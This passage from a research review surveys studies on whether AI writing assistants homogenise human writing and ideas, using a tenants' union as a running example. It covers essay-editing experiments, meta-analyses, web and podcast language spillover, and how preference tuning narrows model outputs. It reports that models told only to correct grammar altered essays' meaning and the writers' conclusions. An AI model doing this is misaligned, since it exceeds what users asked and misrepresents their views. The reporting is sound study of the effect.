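Self-selection cannot affect the second part of the study, in which models revised the 86 pre-ChatGPT essays on self-driving cars. Abdulhai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku five instructions: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay, and expand it.

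One of their measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how often each word occurs before and after editing. If $P$ and $Q$ are the word frequencies of the two drafts and $M$ is their average, then

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The result is 0 if both drafts use every word at the same rate and 1 if they have no words in common. Scores for the students' own revisions clustered around 0.2 to 0.3. General edits by Claude Haiku, the model that altered the essays least, averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5-mini's edits scored above 0.7.

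The models also made the essays less personal. When asked for general edits, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives, while students' revisions typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%. Asking for minimal edits helped only a little, since pronouns still fell by 31% to 56%.

Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models significantly changed what the essays meant and often altered the writer's conclusion. On this topic, all three models moved the essays toward support for self-driving cars rather than simply making them neutral.

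The models in the grammar test also received the expert's comments, which often concerned claims and evidence and so could have prompted changes beyond grammar. But the comments seem to have limited the changes, since emotional language changed even more without them. A writer who wants only the mistakes fixed is probably better off with an ordinary grammar corrector, which in Malik and Awan's test removed much less of an author's recognisable style than a language model did.

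### The average across experiments

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI and people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of $d = 0.334$, where

$$d = \frac{\text{mean similarity with AI} - \text{mean similarity without AI}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

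If the scores follow a bell curve, an AI-assisted piece picked at random will be closer to its peers than an unassisted one about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The result held up under sensitivity analyses and showed no sign of arising from journals' preference for positive findings.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, explains that the meta-analysis sorted tasks into four groups: idea generation, open-ended divergent thinking, writing and visual art. The effect was strongest in idea generation, where people solve a defined problem such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker in divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. The meta-analysis found no strong evidence of differences among the other three groups. A complaint to a landlord has a defined purpose, so on this evidence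 it may be more prone to the effect than an open-ended imaginative task.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity. Its estimate was 0.86 standard deviations, which would make the assisted piece the more typical one about 73% of the time. That estimate rests on only six results from four studies, and it falls to 0.66 without one outlier. It also leaves out the increase in diversity found in an experiment by Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, which the meta-analysis used only to compare the creativity of humans and AI. The newer, smaller estimate is the better guide.

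Neither average predicts what a particular assistant will do. Holzner and colleagues calculate that about 94% of the variation among their six results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

### Why some experiments find no loss

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 volunteers for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Before answering, each person saw a set of example ideas and ranked them. In the control condition, all six examples came from earlier participants. In the other conditions, ChatGPT had written a few or many of the examples, and the researchers varied whether they labelled these as AI ideas. Each answer then became an example for the next participants in the same condition, in chains of 20.

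People who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied pool of ideas than the control group, whether or not the AI ideas were labeled. Their individual ideas were no more creative. The pools differed because, without AI, the ideas in a chain became slightly more alike each round as people picked up one another's suggestions. This loss of variety disappeared when people saw many AI ideas.

Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that their participants merely saw AI ideas, whereas people in most other studies worked with an AI directly. They also suggest that adding AI ideas to a group's own can keep everyone from settling on the same thing.

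The comparison group may matter even more. Doshi and Hauser compared assisted writers with people who wrote alone and had nothing in common to copy, so giving many writers ideas from one model could easily make their stories more alike. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people in the control group were already copying from a shared pool of one another's ideas, and adding ChatGPT's ideas diluted that pool. If the union's members already adapt their complaints from a template in a group chat, an assistant might make the complaints more varied, but it might make them more alike among tenants who write alone.

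How people use the assistant also matters, and it may explain why *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* found no homogenization. In that experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. About 70% of the students with access to AI used it, most often to have a concept explained (56%), and only 29% had it draft text. Most of them, like the light users in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, got help from the model but wrote their own essays.

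That explanation fits, but there are others. Any effect on the students who used AI was diluted because 30% of those with access did not use it. All the students also received a link to the same introductory reading on their topic, which would have made even the unassisted essays somewhat alike.

In some writing processes, AI does most of the work and a person contributes at one stage. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely varied which stage that is. Results from suggestion tools may therefore be a poor guide to an assistant that plans, drafts and revises with little supervision.

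Finally, experiments can disagree because they measure different features of the text. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, a model rewrote 1,375 student essays under three different instructions. The variance in how the essays linked their parts together fell by 70% to 78%, so the typical distance from the average roughly halved. But the essays became more varied in the number of perspectives they considered.

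### After the tool is gone

Researchers can only find out whether convergence lasts by taking the assistant away and testing people again. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students in two groups. On the first day, everyone worked alone on two creative tasks, and ideas were equally similar within each group. For the next five days, 31 of the students used ChatGPT and the other 30 did not. Everyone worked alone again on day 7 and in a follow-up a month later, which asked them to list uses for a sponge.

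The ChatGPT group did better while they had the tool, but the researchers report that the advantage was gone by day 7. The similarity remained in the follow-up, where the average cosine similarity was 0.39 among former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others.

If this result holds, the drawback of using an assistant lasts after people stop, but the benefit doesn't. The evidence is weak because the sample is small, the follow-up used a single task, and two of the paper's tables give conflicting creativity scores for that day. One of those tables shows a significant advantage for the former ChatGPT users. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of persistence when they pooled the studies that tested people afterwards, but they call the evidence preliminary because there were few such studies.

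The experiment with 211 students found no such carry-over a week later, but the two findings are compatible. It used a detector to check for the style of AI text after one session, while Liu and colleagues compared ideas after five days of use. People might quickly drop a borrowed style but keep returning to the same few ideas. The union could check for both effects by asking members to write one complaint without the assistant after several weeks, then comparing former users with members who never had it.

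### What readers conclude about the author

Assistance also changes how readers see the author. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political propositions, and to list reasons and write a paragraph for each one. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on either the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

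Participants edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. Another 10,017 people then rated both versions without knowing which was which. The main comparison left out cases where the participant had preferred their own paragraph.

| How the writer or text seemed | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
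| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also guessed that the writers were better educated and richer, and the odds that they took a writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high. This is an advantage for some writers. An Indian applicant whose email loses its Indian style may escape a reader's prejudice, which helps explain why people accept edits that make them sound like everyone else.

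To readers, the writers became more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities the researchers measured. Much of this came from larger changes to weaker writing. People whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, compared with 2.6 for those who already seemed confident. The effects were about half as large when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph as when it had only a rating or a list of reasons.

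Writers welcomed some of these changes and objected to others. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, they gave 81 to seeming clearer and 35 to seeming more extreme. They still chose the AI paragraphs, even when warned about the unwelcome effects. In a further test with 8,798 people, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and they found AI text more persuasive when it distorted the writer more.

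The finding that assistance makes writers seem more extreme appears to contradict the rise in neutral essays that Abdulhai and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that the models received different amounts of information about the writer's opinion. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the model always received a rating, reasons or a paragraph that showed where the writer stood, and it put that position more forcefully. The heavy users in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues could ask for an essay without saying what they thought, which left the model to give a balanced answer. Differences in topic and in who judged the texts may also have contributed, and nobody has yet varied the amount of opinion in the request while holding those constant. If this explanation is right, a tenant who asks for "a letter about the heating" may get something too even-handed to be useful,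 while one who asks for a rent cut may get a letter that sounds more forceful than they meant.

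## Looking for the effect in published writing and speech

The tenants' union may not be able to run a trial, but it probably has complaints going back years. If their style has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, there are three likely reasons. Members may be sending text that AI wrote or edited. They may be writing in a style they picked up from AI, which would be spillover. Or the style may have been changing anyway. Researchers who study published writing have the same problem on a larger scale, and with most of their data they cannot separate AI's own writing from people's imitation of it.

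### How much of the web AI writes

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language webpages for the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. The detector flagged 10% of the pages collected in July 2026. Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, and among pages dated after its release, the detector flagged 35%. Pew found dates on only 10% to 15% of pages, and those pages may not be typical of the rest.

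A raw count like this can be wrong in both directions, because detectors flag some human text and miss some AI text. If a detector flags a share $q$ of all pages, wrongly flags a share $f$ of human pages and catches a share $s$ of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

If a detector catches 50% of AI-written pages, wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, and flags 10% of all pages, then the true share of AI-written pages would be about 18%.

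Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate correction to 5.1 million pages in many languages. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central ones. Their figure is probably closer to the truth than Pew's 10%, though it depends on how well the detectors' test texts resemble real webpages. Both studies estimate how much text AI wrote or edited, so they can't show whether people are imitating AI's style. A person who has absorbed that style might also set off a detector.

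### Why more "delve" need not mean less variety

Bestvater and colleagues also counted words and punctuation that AI favours. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, a set of words including "delve" and "tapestry" became more than twice as frequent between early 2023 and early 2024, then stayed roughly level. Em dash use hardly changed until 2025, then rose sharply. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports a similar order in nearly 150,000 press releases from members of the US Congress, where AI-favoured words began to rise in 2023 and 2024 and em dashes jumped in 2025. New staff or a new political climate could also have changed the style of the releases.

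*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) is the widest study of this kind. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language, all from before ChatGPT, and compared the model's endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. He then measured how often the 20 words the model most overused in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common.

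The AI-favoured words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8, and in Persian their use fell by a third. Some of this variation may come from changes in the collection's mix of news sites, which Juzek could not check. Many of the words were already slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT. The sharper rise afterwards suggests AI played some part, but the data cannot show whether AI wrote the articles or influenced the journalists.

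Juzek points out that his result does not mean languages are becoming more alike. Even within one language, AI-favoured words can spread while variety increases. Suppose the union scores complaints for formality. Those that people write have a variance of 4, those that AI writes have a variance of 1, and the two averages are 3 points apart. If AI writes a share $a$ of the complaints, the variance of the whole collection is

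$$V = 4(1-a) + a + 9a(1-a)$$

The last term accounts for the variety added by mixing two different styles. With no AI text, $V$ is 4. It rises to 5 when AI writes a third of the complaints, returns to 4 when AI writes two-thirds, and falls to 1 when AI writes them all. The words AI uses more often than people do would become steadily more common as its share grew. An early before-and-after comparison could therefore show an increase in variety, even though universal adoption would remove most of it.

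In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), AI rewrites of single articles made actual news coverage more varied in meaning, because the existing articles on each topic were already much alike. The same kind of rewriting reduced diversity in a more varied set of texts. The rewrites also left out information from their sources, so the added diversity did not mean the reporting was richer.

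### Sourati and colleagues on writing style

A study has to measure variety directly to show homogenization. Sourati and colleagues did this in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, using more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Three of the datasets (Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts) span several years, and the other four pair people's writing with facts about the writers.

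Each text in the three long-running datasets received a complexity score, which averages four measures of vocabulary and one of sentence structure. The researchers then fitted a model to the variance of the scores in each month:

$$\sigma^2_m = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Time}_m + \beta_2\,\text{Onset}_m + \beta_3\,\text{Post}_m + \varepsilon_m$$

Time is the number of months since the start of the series, so $\beta_1$ is the trend before ChatGPT's release. Onset changes from 0 to 1 at the release, so $\beta_2$ is any sudden jump at that point. Post is the number of months since the release, so $\beta_3$ is the change in the trend.

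They also ran a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series help predict another. They used it to see whether the share of texts that a detector attributed to AI in earlier months improved predictions of the variance.

| Texts | Trend before ChatGPT | Sudden change at release | Change in trend afterwards | AI share helped predict variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,238 abstracts | Falling | None | Steeper fall | Yes |
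| 318,490 Reddit stories | No clear trend | None | Fall | Yes |
| 379,583 local news articles | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Slight fall | No |

The fall in variance among the abstracts partly continues an earlier trend, although it was nearly three times as fast after ChatGPT's release. The change in the Reddit stories looks more like an effect of AI, but the prediction test is fragile. It used the previous 20 months of both series, so it estimated 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. The sudden drop in local news is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because contributors would have had to adopt it almost at once.

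The rewriting experiment gives firmer evidence about AI-edited text. Rewriting usually reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a cosine similarity above 0.95, which the researchers take to mean that the rewrites kept the original content. But high similarity is weak evidence of that, because the models in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues could reverse a writer's conclusion with a small edit.

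Sourati and colleagues then tested what information about authors was lost when their texts were rewritten. They trained classifiers to predict authors' traits, known from questionnaires or public records, from the original texts, and tested them on the rewritten versions. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the classifiers' advantage over guessing that was lost on the rewritten texts.

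| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The researchers put the average loss at about six points, which is more significant than it sounds because the classifiers were not far above guessing to begin with. After the AI rewrote the texts, the classifiers also more often mistook the writers for older people, men and Democrats. Like a high Idiolect Erasure Rate, these errors show that AI editing disguises people, but they do not prove that it makes them more alike.

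Some of the reported losses are slight. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the link between pronoun use and extraversion among those that weakened, but the correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which made it statistically insignificant.

Rewriting experiments also exaggerate how much published writing has changed so far. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that research abstracts give weaker clues to their authors' native languages than they did before language models. Having a model rewrite every abstract weakened the clues by more than they had weakened between the two periods.

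### More varied words and more similar ideas

Whether college application essays have become more alike depends on what is measured. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compares personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words, but the ideas in their sentences were less varied, and whole essays were more similar in content. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, apparently because of the wording. An earlier version of the paper, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, lists four US universities as the source and reports particularly large shifts among racial and linguistic minority applicants.

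If AI had written some of the essays, one would expect a richer vocabulary. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), AI-generated documents averaged two standard deviations above human ones in lexical diversity. Someone who measured only vocabulary would therefore have concluded that AI was making the applicants' essays more diverse.

The before-and-after comparison has weaknesses. Liu and Shu warned that changes in text length can distort studies like this, and listed a study of admissions essays among those at risk. During the same period, in June 2023, the US Supreme Court also ended race-conscious admissions but left applicants free to write about how race had affected their lives. That ruling could have changed what minority applicants in particular chose to discuss.

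Moon and colleagues answer part of this with three controlled experiments, some of whose participants were applicants from the main study. Using AI produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas. AI-written or AI-edited text is therefore the most likely explanation for at least part of the change. The change provides little evidence about imitation, because applicants write at home with any tool they like.

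### A change that began too early

Data spanning many years can show that a supposed effect of AI started before the tools existed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* covers 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. The 2024 papers, submitted in September 2023, were the first that authors could have written with ChatGPT.

Words in CHI papers stayed about the same length from 1982 to 2020, then began getting longer in 2021 or 2022. The change accelerated once authors had ChatGPT, and the shift between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 was the largest in the conference's history. Vocabulary also became more varied, by 19% on one measure that adjusts for length. AI may have sped up these changes but did not start them.

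The most direct test of homogenization counted four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of 25 sampled papers. These phrases averaged 0.39% of all distinct phrases from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. If ChatGPT had caused the increase, it should have begun in 2024, and 2026 should probably have been the highest year. The CHI papers therefore provide no good evidence that AI has made papers' phrasing more alike.

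An early version of this measurement showed shared phrasing declining, but the result was unreliable because many of the most common phrases came from the publisher's copyright notice. The text extraction had left that notice in most of the sampled papers from some years and few from others. A standard footer on the union's complaint form could distort its results in the same way.

"Delve" was about nine times as common in 2024 papers as in 2022 papers, then fell back to its old level by 2026. It rose almost as much in papers that never mention language models, so quotations from chatbots don't fully explain the increase. AI probably caused the sudden rise, either by drafting sentences or by influencing the people who wrote them. "Underscore" rose tenfold and has remained high. Any list of words used as signs of AI influence will need regular updating, because some return to their old levels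 within two years.

CHI also nearly tripled in size over the same period, so some of the change may come from newcomers. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) avoids that problem by following the same 2,100 authors from before to after November 2022. Themes in the wider collection converged, but these authors' styles changed in three distinct ways, which an average across all of them would have hidden. One group seemed to be keeping a style that is hard for language models to predict.

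### What speech adds

Discarding every union complaint that an AI detector flags would not isolate imitation of AI's style. The detector would miss lightly edited AI text, and complaints written by the members who had absorbed AI's style most thoroughly would be among the most likely to be discarded. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) studied unscripted speech instead, because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into a live conversation.

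Researchers compared equal numbers of science and technology podcast episodes from before and after 2022, totalling 22.1 million words. Words that AI overuses became about 23% more common on a weighted average, while their synonyms barely changed. "Delve" rose by 47%, but the increase was not statistically significant because the word appeared only roughly 30 times before and 50 after. "Realm" and "crucial", which AI also favours, became less common.

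Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and have since extended it to April 2026. It covers 737,083 hours of podcasts, which the researchers screened for spontaneous conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control, a mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted to match the trend in the favoured word's use before ChatGPT's release. They used any gap that opened afterwards as their estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

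Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44% above its synthetic control, close to the rise that Anderson and colleagues could not confirm. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 rose, 13 of them clearly, and only 2 clearly fell. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, the average change for these words was almost zero, which makes it unlikely that the words were continuing an old trend.

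The podcast data are the best population-level evidence of spillover, though they are uneven. "Delve" rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, by only 9% in a general sample, and not at all in sports. The increase did not last. In the final six months of the data, "delve" was 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. By then the word was widely known as a sign of AI, and newer GPT models used it much less. "Boast" and "meticulous" attracted less notice and remained more common than before.

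Podcasts can't show whether speakers picked up the words from a chatbot, from AI-written articles or from one another. Yakura and colleagues tested whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". When participants described new pictures aloud a few minutes later, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

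The two podcast studies show that some words passed from AI into speech (spillover), but neither measured whether speakers as a group became more alike, so homogenization of unaided speech remains untested. If the union records calls to its helpline, it could measure both spillover and homogenization by comparing how members describe a broken boiler on the phone and in writing. A change that appears only in the written complaints would suggest that AI is writing or editing them. If the same change also appears in the calls, and began after members started using AI, they may have adopted AI's style themselves.

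## Finding the cause in the model

If complaints written with the tenants' union's assistant have become more alike, the most likely cause is that the writers now use the same model. When members make similar requests, the model assigns similar probabilities to the possible opening sentences. If one opening has a probability of 80%, most members will get it instead of the one they would have chosen out of habit when writing alone.

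Several stages of development shape that list, and any of them could narrow it. The base model learns from its pretraining data, which is mostly human text. Developers then usually teach it to reply through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example requests paired with good answers. Preference tuning comes next, and many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The company that deploys the model chooses its standing instructions and how much randomness to allow.

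### How preference tuning concentrates probability

In its standard form, preference tuning gives each possible answer $y$ a reward $r(y)$, an estimate of how much raters would like it. Training raises the average reward but charges a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities, $p(y)$. The tuned probabilities $\pi(y)$ are the ones that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

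The second sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the tuned model matches the starting model and grows as they diverge. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the solution:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its base probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. (Strictly, $p$ comes from whatever model preference tuning starts with, which is usually a base model after supervised fine-tuning.)

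Suppose the model can open a complaint in three ways, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Opening | Base probability | Reward | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am writing to express my concern" | 0.5 | 1 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.78 |
| "We've had no heat for three weeks" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| "Pick up your phone" | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The chance that two members get the same opening is the sum of the squared probabilities. It rises from 38% before tuning to 65% after.

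The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the model near its starting point. With $\beta$ at 2, the first opening's probability would rise only to 0.58, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it would exceed 0.99. The formula never reduces an answer's probability to zero, so the model could still produce the blunt opening, but few members would see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the pressure to collapse onto one answer comes from maximising reward, and that the penalty only opposes it.

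Tuning doesn't have to reduce variety. Rewards of 0, 0.25 and 0.45 for the same three openings would make them almost equally likely. The trouble is that raters tend to push the other way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that they favour answers the base model already finds likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If the reward is an answer's quality $q$ plus a bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \ln p(y)$, the formula becomes

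$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp(q(y)/\beta)$$

Suppose raters think the three openings are equally good, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5. The exponent is then 2, and squaring the base probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most common opening becomes more likely only because it was already common. Collecting more ratings from the same sort of people would make the estimate of this bias more precise but would not remove the bias.

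Errors in the reward can have a similar effect. Developers usually train a reward model to imitate the raters, because people can't score every answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and found that reward models agreed with people less when the answers were of similar quality. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a mistaken difference of 0.5 in the rewards of two equally good answers multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scored one by 2.7.

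### Why switching assistants may not help

Letting the union's members choose among several companies' assistants may not restore much variety, because different companies' models can give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case.

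The 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues give for answers to unrelated requests is a poor baseline for those similarities, since any two answers about phone cases will have something in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how they identified different ideas. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

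Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the study had no human baseline. When asked for a metaphor involving time, the original models used a river in 90% of their answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does the same might only be copying them faithfully.

In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models, then compared the people with seven models, each from a different company. Their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), gives the average cosine distance between two test-takers' answers, where a higher number means more variety.

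| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Creative uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as people's. The gap in the first test narrowed when the researchers kept only one-word uses (0.708 against 0.850), which suggests that phrasing and length explained part of it. Models in Meta's Llama family were, on average, not significantly more alike than unrelated models. On this evidence, a choice of vendors would do little for the union.

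One-word answers also avoid the difficulties of embeddings, because two answers either match or they don't. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name an example from each of 96 categories, such as trees and tools. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, whereas 31% of people named it first in an older survey. Across 20 categories that appeared in both studies, each group's most common answer made up an average of 69% of answers for the models and 36% for the people. The comparison is rough because the survey's participants were US undergraduates who had to list many examples. Countries were an exception, as 66% of the students named the United States while the models' answers were more varied.

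*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that companies' models give similar responses because they are trained on overlapping web text, with similar objectives and similar tuning. In Dolan (2026), *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, Wenger says shared data was the starting point for her research. These explanations are plausible, but a survey of finished products cannot separate their effects.

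It is also unclear whether the models are getting more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the models were asked for creative uses of an object, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On everyday open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. The study did not control for answer length, which can raise embedding similarity by itself. Parikh found no general trend once he compared models of the same tier. Several companies' models had become more conventional, but some of Anthropic's newest had become less so.

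### Comparing a base model with its tuned versions

Padmakumar and He found that InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied than GPT-3's, but comparing two finished models cannot show which stage of tuning caused the difference. To find out, a tester needs copies of the same model saved after each stage, which some open developers publish.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, an open model family with several versions trained from one base model. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. The table shows how much variety of meaning each post-training stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

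| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (skips the first two stages) | | | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety when it learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model, and fine-tuning on more varied sources typically restored 40% of the lost variety. Preference tuning then removed much of what had been restored. The same method can therefore have very different effects depending on the training data, which may explain why studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), for instance, Mingyi Liu found that supervised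 fine-tuning preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it.

A tester should score quality as well as variety. On a story-writing task, RL-Zero kept almost all the base model's variety, but judges preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. The Think and Instruct versions lost 63% of their variety but won more than 97% of comparisons. Some variety also disappears because the model makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues checked this by measuring variety only among correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 38% on a programming test.

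The union probably can't get the base model behind a commercial assistant, so it would have to run this comparison on an open model and assume the commercial one behaves similarly. It would give every version the same requests, sample many answers to each with the same randomness setting, and look for the point where the answers become less varied.

| Where the answers first become narrow | Likeliest cause |
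|---|---|
| Base model, when it simply continues a text | Pretraining data |
| Base model, but only when the prompt resembles a chat with an assistant | A preference from pretraining that the chat format brings out |
| After supervised fine-tuning | The example answers, or a preference they bring out |
| After preference tuning | The raters, the reward model or a low $\beta$ |
| Only in the deployed product | Standing instructions, sampling settings or the interface |

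A product's settings can matter even when users never see them. Parikh found that 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers with their default reasoning setting than with reasoning switched off. But Karouzos and colleagues recovered almost no variety when they suppressed reasoning in Olmo. Switching reasoning off is therefore worth testing, though it may not work.

### What the base model already prefers

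A base model seems more varied partly because it may continue a prompt instead of answering it. When asked for a metaphor, for example, it may write a list of homework questions. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) therefore tests whether tuning creates a preference for certain answers or reveals one the base model already has.

The researchers first fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught it the form "[topic] is a [something]" but included none of the five test topics. The tuned model still clearly favoured certain metaphors for four of the five. Fine-tuning had taught it only a format, so these preferences probably came from pretraining.

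They then added one metaphor for each topic. When the metaphor was the one the model already used most, its share rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it was the sixth most common, its share reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt metaphors that compared the topic to food. After training on a line comparing time to a sandwich, it still called time a river in 48% of answers. Fine-tuning could override this, but only with five to seven copies of the same example.

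Finally, Fortier and colleagues changed only the base model's prompt. Given just "time is" to continue, the model compared time to a variety of things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's reply might, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river.

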